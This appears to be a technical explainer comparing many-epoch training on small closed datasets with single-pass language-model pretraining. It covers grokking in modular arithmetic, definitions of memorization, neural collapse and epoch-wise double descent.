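# Many-epoch training on small datasets versus single-pass pretraining

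## How often a model sees each example

A neural network learns from examples, and the person training it must decide how many times to use each one. A researcher studying how networks learn may collect a few thousand examples and train a small network on each of them thousands of times. A company building a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, gathers trillions of words and trains the model on most of them only once. Many of the best-known experiments on memorization and generalization use small, heavily repeated datasets because the networks take little compute to train and are simple enough to analyze in detail. Some of their findings may depend on this repetition, so the first step in sorting them is to count how often each example was used.

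### Steps, batches and epochs

A network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. At each training step, the training program takes a group of examples (a batch), measures how badly the network predicts them, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. This measure is called the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

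An epoch is one full pass over the training data. An exposure is one use of an example, so E epochs give each example E exposures. The language model BERT was trained for a million steps on batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens (*BERT*, 2018). Each batch held about 131,000 tokens, so training covered about 131 billion tokens in total. The corpus had 3.3 billion words, so the model went over it about 40 times if each word counts as one token.

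Training loss is the loss on the examples the network learns from. Held-out loss is the average loss on examples set aside and never used for training. The generalization gap is the difference in performance between the two sets. *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples* (Charton and Kempe, 2024) uses "overfitting" to mean that held-out loss starts to rise while training loss keeps falling.

### Forty thousand exposures, or one

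In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind most language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The network trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, and the other 8,940 or so were held out for testing. Every batch contained the whole training set, so one step was one epoch. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, so the network saw each training sum 40,000 times, for a total of about 153 million exposures.

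This is a closed dataset, meaning that training reuses the same finite set of examples until it ends. The run is a standard demonstration of grokking, a long delay between fitting the training set and performing well on held-out examples of the same task. Researchers have described other late effects on closed datasets. In neural collapse, a classifier's last-layer features tend to shrink to one point per class, with the points evenly spaced. This happens in the terminal phase of training, after the classifier gets every training example right. In epoch-wise double descent, held-out error falls, rises and falls again over the epochs.

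*Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) quotes a figure of 15 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Charton and Kempe write that during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, models of that generation see most examples once and a few specialized datasets two or three times. Repeating Llama's corpus as many times as the sums were repeated would take 600 quadrillion tokens.

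Training on each example once is usually called single-pass training. In its purest form, a program draws fresh examples from the same source at every step, and almost none recurs. Web text is less pure because, as Charton and Kempe point out, pretraining corpora contain many copied sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, so a model can see the same passage many times within one epoch.

### Why a single pass shows no generalization gap

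Researchers usually monitor a training run by plotting the loss on each batch, measured just before the network trains on it. During the first pass through the data, the network hasn't yet trained on that text, so the loss is also a kind of test loss.

Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, gives the argument in a few lines. Write $w_t$ for the weights just before step $t$ and $B_t$ for the batch that arrives at that step. The weights depend on the earlier batches $B_1, \dots, B_{t-1}$ and on nothing in $B_t$. If $B_t$ comes independently from the same source as the rest, then

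$$\mathrm{E}[\,\mathrm{loss}(w_t, B_t) \mid w_t\,] = L(w_t),$$

where $L(w_t)$ is the expected loss on a new example, the quantity that held-out loss estimates. In statistical language the loss on the incoming batch is an unbiased estimate of it. The step that follows likewise pushes the weights, on average, towards lower loss on new data.

From the second epoch on, the equation fails. The weights have already been trained on $B_t$, so the loss on it can be lower than the loss on new data. The target of training has also changed. If each input in a finite dataset appears with only one answer, the loss is lowest when the network puts all its probability on that answer, even where the source would sometimes have given another. Training on such a dataset for long enough pushes the network towards this false certainty.

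Training loss measures different things in the two settings. In many-epoch training, it is mostly the loss on examples the model has already trained on, while in a single pass it is the loss on examples the model has not yet trained on. The training and held-out curves in single-pass pretraining are therefore expected to overlap, even if the model has memorized some of its training data.

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. In a blog series on rebuilding a small GPT-2, Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, trained one model for a single pass over 6.4 billion tokens. Its training loss over the last stretch was 2.98, well below its held-out loss of 3.32. Thomas attributed the difference, which could be mistaken for a generalization gap, to an easy run of text. A related model that made two passes over 3.2 billion tokens ended with a training loss of 3.55, above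 its held-out loss of 3.33, even though every batch in the second half of training was a repeat.

Finding a real gap between loss on seen and unseen text after a single pass requires testing the model again on examples it has already trained on. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) did this in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* by running finished models over their own training batches in the original order. One set of these models had 610 million parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens without repetition. Loss on the early batches was close to loss on unseen text, so later training had mostly erased what the models learned from those particular batches. Loss on batches from a later stretch of the run was lower. The lowest loss wasn't always on the final batches, because most schedules shrink the step size as training finishes, so those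 batches change the model little.

Tests of whether a text was in a model's training data support the same conclusion. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied one of the strongest known tests to models of up to 1 billion parameters. The test worked, but in practical settings it scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) names training for about one epoch as one reason such tests do poorly.

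In theory, the gap after one pass can also be large. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) constructs problems in which a single pass ends with low loss on new examples and high loss on the ones already seen, by a margin that does not shrink as the dataset grows. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and the gap is in the opposite direction from overfitting. But they show that having no gap during the pass doesn't guarantee having none afterwards.

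### From a hundred epochs to one, and back

Early transformer language models were trained on the same data many times. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained the first GPT for 100 epochs on just over 7,000 unpublished books (*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, 2018). BERT's count is usually given as 40 epochs, but that is probably too high because 90% of the training steps used sequences of 128 tokens instead of 512, according to the paper's appendix. If the batches still held 256 sequences, the model processed about 43 billion tokens, or about 13 epochs.

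Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how many passes GPT-2 made over its training data, the 40 GB of web text described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). Later authors have had to guess. Charton and Kempe give 20, and Thomas estimated about 42 from second-hand data but called the numbers shaky. The GPT-2 team found similar performance on training and held-out text and concluded that even the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still underfitted the data. If the guesses are roughly right, tens of passes need not create a wide gap between training and held-out performance when the dataset is large relative to the model.

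Komatsuzaki (2019) argued for single-epoch training in *One Epoch Is All You Need*. He argued that going over a dataset E times is roughly like going once over E shuffled copies of it, which reduces variety, and that new web text was cheap compared with training. His main test used a model with 45 million parameters and a fixed length of 65,000 steps. One run made ten passes over 45 million tokens of news sentences, and another made one pass over 450 million. The single-pass run matched the ten-epoch run's best held-out loss after about 20,000 steps, a speedup of 3.3 times. For a model with 18 million parameters, the speedup was 1.9 times.

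Komatsuzaki also found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, only slowed a single-pass run because there was no overfitting to prevent. He noted that the average loss over the last few training batches could stand in for a test score, which is a practical form of Aitchison's point. His experiments were small, with no model above 128 million parameters, and he was speculating when he suggested that BERT or GPT-2 might cost ten times less to train this way. But later practice moved toward single-pass training. Charton and Kempe trace the growth of datasets, counted without repeats, from under 10 billion tokens for GPT-2 to 300 billion for GPT-3 and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3, and *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) treated roughly one epoch as the norm.

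That norm depended on the supply of new text growing as fast as computing power, which it no longer does. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites projections that the stock of high-quality human text may be largely used up within a few years, while computing power keeps growing. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) add in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that raw text is still abundant. Developers filter it heavily and reuse the best parts, so the shortage is of high-quality text, and it is worse in mathematics, code and languages with little written material.

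Repetition is therefore coming back, and researchers have begun to measure its drawbacks. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, for example, Chai and Xiong (2026) compare repeated tokens with fresh ones. Some work goes far beyond a few extra passes. The "slowrun" benchmark, described in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), fixes a sample of 100 million tokens and sets essentially no limit on computing power. *q0* (2026) proposes "hyper-epoch" pretraining, which spreads hundreds of epochs on a fixed corpus across a population of models and combines their predictions. Small experiments and language-model research diverged after 2019 in how many times a model sees each example, but the gap has started to narrow.

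### Two meanings of "overtrained"

In the literature on language models, "overtrained" usually means trained on many tokens for each parameter, though people also use the word for a model that has gone over the same examples too often. The reference point for the first meaning is about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla's developers arrived at that ratio in 2022 when they worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more text. Models trained far above it are usually overtrained on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a developer who expects heavy use accepts a more expensive training run in exchange for a smaller model that is cheaper to operate.

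Ratios far above 20 tokens per parameter are now routine. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports a survey of 257 base models, in which the median for ordinary (dense) models was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. Llama 2 7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is about 290 per parameter, or 14 times the recommended ratio. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) mistakenly puts it at about 290 times the recommended ratio.

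In Chai and Xiong's notation, a model with N parameters that makes R passes over U unique tokens trains on D = RU tokens, so its tokens per parameter are D/N = R × (U/N). This ratio can be high because the model makes many passes or because it trains on a lot of distinct text, and you can't tell which from the ratio alone. At the survey's median ratio, a model with half a billion parameters needs 3.4 trillion tokens. A corpus the size of Llama 3's is several times larger than that, so it could supply them without repetition.

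| Run | Distinct examples or tokens | Exposures of each | Total uses per parameter | Distinct items per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, Nanda and colleagues | 3,830 sums | 40,000 | about 680 | 0.017 |
| Ten epochs, Komatsuzaki | 45 million tokens | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| One epoch, Komatsuzaki | 450 million tokens | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion tokens | mostly 1 | about 1,900 | up to about 1,900 |

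The modular-addition row assumes roughly 227,000 parameters, the sum of the layer sizes in the paper, and counts whole sums instead of tokens. That run and Llama 3 8B are within a factor of three in total uses per parameter, but their exposures differ by a factor of tens of thousands. Komatsuzaki's two runs also have different exposures, even though this ratio is identical for both. Exposures are what matter here, so it is best not to use "overtrained" without explanation.

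### Three meanings of "memorized"

"Memorized" is used even more loosely. Often it means only that the loss on a training example is low, or lower than it would be if the model had not trained on that example. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) defines the term precisely by measuring the loss on an example when it first appears in training, and again after the model has trained on other text for a set number of tokens. The example counts as memorized if the loss is still well below its first value. An example can meet this definition even if the model cannot reproduce a line of it, and part of the drop in loss may come from general improvement in the model's predictions.

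In work on classifiers, "memorization" often means fitting arbitrary labels. If a researcher labels a set of pictures at random and the network still learns to get every one right, it must have stored the answers case by case, because there is no rule to find. Modular addition does have a rule, but a network can still store the training sums individually. Nanda and colleagues use "memorization" for the early phase in which their network fits the training sums but fails on the rest.

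Privacy and copyright concerns usually focus on whether training text can be extracted from a model. Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a training passage word for word, typically after a prompt containing its opening. A single wrong word can break the match, so a test for verbatim memorization can miss passages that the model reproduces almost exactly. The test can also give false positives, since a model may complete a list of the months correctly whether or not it trained on that particular page.

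## Delayed generalization in small closed datasets

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported grokking in small transformers trained on some of the entries in an arithmetic table and tested on the rest. Its best-known example is division modulo 97, in which x divided by y is the number z such that y × z leaves a remainder of x when divided by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98 leaves a remainder of 1. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such equations, since y can't be zero, and the network trained on half of them, or 4,656. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol that didn't indicate its size, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it.

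Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. If this run used the paper's usual batch size of 512, the network was trained on each equation at most about 110 times before it fit the training set and roughly 110,000 times before it generalized. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall. Someone who stopped training when the held-out loss started rising, a common precaution against overfitting, would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

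The run is an extreme case. To show how late generalization can begin, Power and colleagues switched off weight decay and raised the training limit from 100,000 steps to a million. Delayed generalization was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. With larger training sets, the training and held-out curves stayed closer together.

"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" measured how the time to generalize depends on the amount of training data, using a table of the results of combining two rearrangements of five objects. When the network trained on about 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by between five and eight. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and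 10,000 steps. On some other tables, the network did not generalize within the training limit. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorized the training entries but did not generalize even with 95% of the table.

### How a network adds with sines and cosines

Power and colleagues showed that something changed late in training, but not what the network had learned. Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network learned in their main run, which trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113.

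Picture a clock face with 113 marks instead of 12. To add 100 and 50, start at 0, move the hand forward 100 marks and then 50 more. The hand passes 0 once and stops at 37, which is the remainder when you divide 150 by 113. The network adds in much the same way. Its first layer turns each number $a$ into the position of a hand, described by the sine and cosine of the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$ is called the frequency, and it sets how many marks the hand moves for each unit. The middle layers then combine the positions for $a$ and $b$ using two identities from school trigonometry:

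$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output layer scores each candidate answer $c$ based on $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens only for the correct remainder among the 113 candidates.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998. For $k = 35$, the same answer gets −0.990, so adding the two scores separates it from the correct answer. The network in the main run used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

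Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by editing the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise. These edits are stronger evidence than finding wave patterns in the weights, because they show that the network's answers depend on those waves.

### What happens during the delay

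Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much the network relied on it at each point in training. They tracked the training loss with the five frequencies removed, which reflects how well the network performs without the algorithm, and the loss with only those frequencies kept, which reflects how well the algorithm performs alone.

Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training data. Its training loss fell even with the five frequencies removed, so the network was not yet using them. Held-out loss remained high.

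From about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, training and held-out loss stayed roughly flat, but the training loss calculated without the five frequencies rose. The network increasingly relied on the general algorithm for sums it already got right, and its weights shrank. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation.

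Between about epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost its memorized answers and the held-out loss suddenly dropped. Nanda and colleagues call this phase cleanup and attribute it to weight decay, which in this run shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step. The memorized and general solutions both fit the training sums, but the general one uses smaller weights. Once the general circuit is complete, weight decay can remove the memorized answers without raising the training loss much.

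Held-out accuracy is therefore a late sign of generalization in this network, because the memorized answers interfered with the general circuit on new sums even after it had formed. The timing of generalization varied more than that of memorization. Five runs from different random starting points had all finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400 but went through the later phases at different times.

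### How much data produces a delay

Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with different fractions of the table and other moduli. The results below are for one-layer transformers with the same weight decay as the main run.

| Modulus | Share of pairs used for training | Number of training sums | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 10% or 20% | about 1,280 or 2,550 | No generalization within 40,000 epochs |
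| 113 | 30% to 50% | about 3,830 to 6,380 | Generalization after a delay |
| 113 | 60% or more | about 7,660 or more | Immediate generalization |
| 401 | 5% or 10% | about 8,040 or 16,080 | Memorization only |
| 401 | 20% or 30% | about 32,160 or 48,240 | Immediate generalization |

"Immediate" means that training and held-out loss fell together, even if both took many epochs to fall.

In addition modulo 113, generalization is delayed when the training set is of intermediate size. With too few sums, the network only memorizes them, and with enough, it learns the rule as it fits the training set. Nanda and colleagues suggest that more data favors the general algorithm because its size stays fixed, while the memorizing solution has to grow with every sum it stores.

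They couldn't produce a delay with 401 as the modulus. At a share of 30%, they tried six weight decay settings between 0.3 and 8, and the network generalized immediately each time. The middle range may lie between 10% and 20%, which they didn't test, or it may not exist.

Neither the share nor the number of sums used for training is enough on its own to predict the outcome. Training on 20% of the sums fails with modulus 113 but succeeds at once with modulus 401. With modulus 113, 3,830 sums are enough, while 16,080 are too few with modulus 401.

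### Whether weight decay is necessary

Without weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' network memorized the training data but did not generalize. It also showed no sign of a general circuit forming, so it was probably not about to generalize when training stopped. The network generalized sooner with stronger weight decay, taking about 20,000 epochs at a setting of 0.3, between 5,000 and 10,000 at 1, and about 3,000 at 3. (A sentence in the paper's appendix swaps the epoch counts for 0.3 and 3, but the order given here matches the paper's graphs and the rest of its text.) Dropout worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights did not.

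These numbers roughly fit a rule that Kim (2026) proposed in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*. When weight decay is weak, the delay is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate (the step size) and the weight decay. Kim derived this for linear models and found the same scaling in modular addition. In the runs of Nanda and colleagues, ten times as much weight decay shortened the delay by a factor of about seven. Grokking also occurs outside transformers, and researchers have proved that it occurs in ridge regression, a simple linear method.

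Weight decay can also be too strong. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, with 84 learning rates and 90 weight decay settings. Some networks only memorized the training set, some generalized, some fitted the training set but later stopped fitting it, and others never fitted it. In the paper's examples, the network that stopped fitting its training set had about ten times the weight decay of the one that generalized, although their learning rates also differed.

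But weight decay can't be a general requirement, because the network in Power and colleagues' original run generalized without it. That run had 25 times as many steps as Nanda and colleagues' main run, and it probably used small batches, which add randomness to training. Nanda and colleagues suggest that instabilities in some optimizers can play the same role as weight decay by pushing the network towards simpler solutions. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives explicit conditions under which a mathematical model generalizes late without weight decay. In that model, weight decay can change the length of the delay or stop the model from reaching the target accuracy.

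The outcome can also depend on chance. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, repeated runs of a 12,000-parameter transformer with many random seeds and withdrew three findings based on single seeds: that one task was too hard for the model, that the number of processor threads had an effect, and that using graphics processors was harmful. Changing only the order in which the processor added numbers reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, but the number of successful runs rose only from 74 to 81.

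### Memorization time and generalization time

The size of the network also affects how much data it needs to generalize. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained transformers of different widths on addition modulo 113. The widest model in this comparison needed about 3,000 training sums to generalize almost perfectly, and the narrowest needed about 4,000. Wider models could also memorize more sums with random answers.

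Huang and colleagues concluded that a network groks when it can store the whole training set and that set is large enough to favour the general solution. With fewer examples the network only memorizes, and near the threshold size it partly generalizes. A model too small to store everything memorizes some of the examples and then starts to generalize before its training accuracy is perfect.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that a model's storage capacity doesn't fully explain when delayed generalization appears. Some of their models had more than enough estimated capacity to store the training set but still generalized without delay. They proposed that the delay appears when a model can memorize faster than it can generalize, and they measured the two speeds separately.

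Song and Ye define memorization time as the number of epochs a model needs to reach 99% training accuracy on a dataset with random answers. This dataset contains as much information to store as the real training set, but no rule connects the questions to the answers. Generalization time is the number of epochs a model trained on half of the modular division table needs to reach 99% accuracy on held-out examples. Song and Ye acknowledge that this second measure does not completely isolate generalization, because a model may also memorize while it learns the rule.

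For a fixed table, they found three regimes as the model grows:

- The smallest models fit neither the training set nor the held-out examples within the training budget.
- Medium-sized models generalize before they would have had time to memorize, so there is no delay.
- Larger models memorize first and generalize later.

Larger models memorize and generalize faster, but memorization time falls more steeply with size and eventually drops below generalization time. Song and Ye compared the model size at this crossing point with the smallest size that showed a delay in all ten random seeds. Across ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, the two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988. The crossing point therefore predicted the order of the sizes well, but the delay began in models about 32% smaller than it predicted.

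### The predicted limit near 168

Song and Ye then fitted formulas to the two times. For a model with $P$ weights and a prime modulus $p$,

$$T_{\mathrm{gen}} \approx A\,p^{-0.45}P^{-1.11}, \qquad T_{\mathrm{mem}} \approx B\,e^{15.5 f},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants and $f$ is the fraction of the model's storage capacity that the training set would fill. A larger modulus means a larger table: half of it is 4,656 examples at 97 and 19,306 at 197. For a model of a given size, $f$ therefore rises with the modulus, and memorization takes longer. Generalization time falls slightly.

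In these formulas, memorization is faster than generalization only for a middle range of model sizes. Small models have too little capacity to memorize quickly. For very large models, memorization time levels off at about three epochs while generalization time keeps falling, although these models are outside the range where the formulas are reliable. The middle range shrinks as the modulus grows and vanishes at a modulus of about 167.9 (95% interval 149 to 193), above which no model should show a consistent delay.

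Song and Ye tested the prediction on larger primes. At 197 and 199, they trained models with roughly 100,000 to 10 million weights, using ten seeds for each size. No size showed a delay in all ten seeds, and the same was true at 193. But they found five exceptions above the predicted limit, at 173, 181 and 191. They also reduced the training share at 197 from 50% to 40%, 30% and 25%, which leaves less to memorize. The delay came back, starting at about 760,000, 210,000 and 110,000 weights. This is perhaps the best evidence for their account, because the modulus stayed the same and only the amount of training data changed.

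The number 168 is less certain than the trend. Song and Ye also measured the two times directly at several larger primes, using five seeds, and found that the curves still crossed at six primes above the limit, including 197, although the formulas had predicted no crossing above it. The test also depends on counting a delay only if it appears in every seed, so one model size at 197 was counted as having no delay even though eight of its ten seeds had one.

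Song and Ye also set a very low threshold for a delay. They count a run if held-out accuracy reaches 98% even one epoch after training accuracy reaches 99%. Many of the shortest delays for a given model size lasted between 1 and 16 epochs, compared with roughly 110,000 epochs for the delay Power and colleagues reported. Song and Ye's results are therefore better evidence of when memorization starts to come first than of why generalization can take so long afterwards.

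### More data can also slow learning

In the experiments so far, adding data shortened the delay or removed it. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) asked whether adding data also keeps reducing the number of training steps needed to generalize. Their main task came from a standard method for aligning DNA sequences. The network received two five-letter strings and had to produce a 6 × 6 table of scores with every entry correct. There are about a million possible pairs of strings, and the training sets ranged from 200 to 100,000 pairs.

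The networks generalized in the fewest steps at an intermediate dataset size. With more data, held-out accuracy rose almost as soon as training accuracy, but both rose later. The pattern depends on the task, since direct multiplication of three-digit numbers showed no such slowdown.

So and colleagues also found that adding examples could make the networks fit the training set faster. This happened around the dataset size at which the networks began to generalize. They suspected that the networks were already getting some training answers from a partly learned rule, and tested this by attaching four random bits to each table. No rule predicts those bits, so the network has to memorize them. With larger datasets, the networks got the whole table right before the four random bits.

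Early in training, accuracy on the training tables roughly equaled held-out accuracy plus accuracy on the random bits. This suggests that the networks were learning the rule and memorizing examples at the same time. The pattern in Nanda and colleagues' main run, where memorization finishes long before generalization shows, is therefore only one possibility on a closed dataset.

To explain the slowdown, So and colleagues used a simpler task, Rule 90. It starts with a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, and a cell in the next row is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. If the starting cells are random, knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the answer. In a small sample, however, one neighbour will match the answer slightly more often than chance, which gives the network a first clue. These accidental clues weaken as the sample grows.

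Two experiments support this explanation. Networks learned faster from large datasets when the starting rows contained mostly ones, which adds such clues, even though the test rows were still uniformly random. Balancing a dataset of 2,000 examples to remove the single-neighbour clues from the first step made networks take longer to fit it. The explanation is less certain for the DNA task, where So and colleagues did not measure similar clues. The number of exposures may also matter, because each example in a larger dataset appears fewer times in a fixed number of steps at the same batch size.

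### Why these experiments can't settle the role of repetition

A small closed dataset is good for establishing that grokking exists. Researchers know every possible question and its answer, so a high held-out score can't come from unnoticed copies of the training examples. They can also train hundreds of networks, varying one setting at a time, which is how they found the conditions on data, regularization and model size under which grokking occurs.

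The experiments also show that heavy repetition doesn't always produce a delay. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on either 30% or 60% of the table. At any given epoch, the networks had trained on each sum in their set the same number of times, but only the smaller set produced a delay. The difference must come from the number of distinct sums.

These runs can't show whether grokking needs repetition, because all of them repeat their data. The usual training curve of a single-pass run couldn't reveal delayed generalization either, since it already measures performance on new examples. To find out what repetition contributes, researchers have to compare a network that keeps seeing the same examples with one that gets fresh examples of the same task. Nanda and colleagues also tried this on a few tasks.

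## Training past zero error: neural collapse and other late effects

Grokking is one of several effects researchers have found by training a network after it has fitted its training set. They found most of the others in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier can get every training picture right and still have a loss above zero. If it gives the right class a probability of 0.6, its answer counts as correct but the loss is 0.51, while at a probability of 0.99 the loss is 0.01. Training after every picture is classified correctly, called the terminal phase, keeps reducing this loss.

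A network reaches this phase only if it can fit the whole training set. It needs enough weights to store whatever it can't derive from a rule, and the labels must not contradict one another. If the same picture appears four times, labelled "cat" three times and "dog" once, no network can get all four right. The lowest possible average loss on them is 0.56, which the network reaches by giving "cat" a probability of 75%.

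### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets of digits (MNIST and SVHN), clothing (FashionMNIST) and photographs (CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and ImageNet). Training lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the others. They cut ImageNet to 600 pictures in each of its 1,000 classes, but one run still involved 180 million image exposures. Several of the datasets contain wrong or inconsistent labels that can prevent a perfect fit, so they counted the terminal phase as starting when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet.

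The last layer of a classifier receives a list of numbers for each picture, its features, and computes a score for every class from them. The average of the features over one class is the class mean. Papyan and colleagues found four changes in this layer, which continued well into the terminal phase:

- The features of each class shrink towards their class mean. The measure is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the spread of features around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the spread of the class means around the overall mean, $C$ is the number of classes and $\dagger$ marks a form of matrix inverse. It falls towards zero.
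- The class means, taken as arrows from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart. One measure is the standard deviation of their lengths divided by the average length. Another is the average distance between the cosine of each pair's angle and $-1/(C-1)$.
- The weights that the last layer uses to score a class line up with that class's mean. The measure is the squared distance between the full set of weights and the full set of means, after rescaling both to the same overall size.
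- The network comes to choose whichever class mean is nearest. The measure is the share of test pictures on which the network and this simple rule disagree.

The last two changes follow from the first two. Papyan and colleagues proved that if the features have fully collapsed to equally spaced class means, the best last layer for those features must line up with the means and assign each example to the class with the nearest mean.

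With three classes of equal size, the whole arrangement fits on a sheet of paper. Write $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ for the class means measured from the overall mean, and give each a length of 1. Because they are measured from their own average, they add up to zero. If every pair has the same angle $\theta$ between them, then

$$0 = |m_1 + m_2 + m_3|^2 = 3 + 6\cos\theta,$$

so $\cos\theta = -1/2$ and the angle is 120 degrees. The three means are the corners of an equilateral triangle. The same calculation for $C$ classes gives $-1/(C-1)$, which is about 96 degrees for ten classes and almost exactly a right angle for a thousand.

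The triangle also shows what is left for training to do. After full collapse, the last layer's weights are $\lambda m_1$, $\lambda m_2$ and $\lambda m_3$ for some positive number $\lambda$. A picture from the first class gets a score of $\lambda$ for the right class and $-\lambda/2$ for each wrong one. Classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. The loss on this picture is therefore

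$$\ln\left(1 + 2e^{-3\lambda/2}\right).$$

The loss is 0.37 when $\lambda$ is 1 and 0.001 when $\lambda$ is 5, though the network gives the same answers in both cases. Once the geometry has settled, the loss can fall further only if the scores grow.

The effect on held-out accuracy was mostly small. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median change of 0.35 percentage points. It fell in the other three, two of them on ImageNet, the largest dataset, where DenseNet dropped from 65.0% to 62.4%. Papyan and colleagues also chose the learning rate for each combination by its test error in the final epoch, which favours runs that improve late. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the geometry, which was similar across networks and datasets.

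### Epoch-wise double descent

In neural collapse, the loss falls steadily as the arrangement of the features changes, but held-out error may not fall steadily. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet18 networks for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. In one set of runs, they gave 20% of the pictures a random wrong label. They drew these labels once, before training, and kept them fixed. The training data included randomly shifted and mirrored versions of each picture, all with the same label.

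In a large network, test error fell, rose to a peak around the time training error approached zero, and then fell again. In a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In networks too small to fit the data, test error kept falling.

To explain the three patterns, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches close to zero training error. Longer training raises this number. Test error peaks when the number roughly matches the size of the training set. At that point the network can barely fit the data, and there is effectively only one way to do it, so fitting a wrong label also disturbs the network's predictions for other pictures. With more training, many fits become possible, including some that match the wrong labels with little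 effect on other predictions. Noisy labels sharpen the peak because the network has to fit more examples that don't follow the general pattern.

This account has a mathematical basis in linear models but is informal for deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues developed it for networks of different sizes and extended it to training time. They suspect that noise matters only because it makes the data a poor match for the network, so other kinds of difficulty could have the same effect. But in their summary of experiments, no setting without added noise showed epoch-wise double descent, although several showed a peak as the networks got larger.

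Later work supports the idea that epochwise double descent requires both label noise and enough network capacity. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports no double descent on CIFAR-10 at any tested network width when fewer than 2.5% of labels were wrong. The effect also disappeared at 20% label noise when the data were reduced to their 100 or fewer strongest directions of variation, which may mean that the networks used faint details to store the wrong labels. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), only networks wide enough to fit the noisy training set had a second descent within 4,000 epochs.

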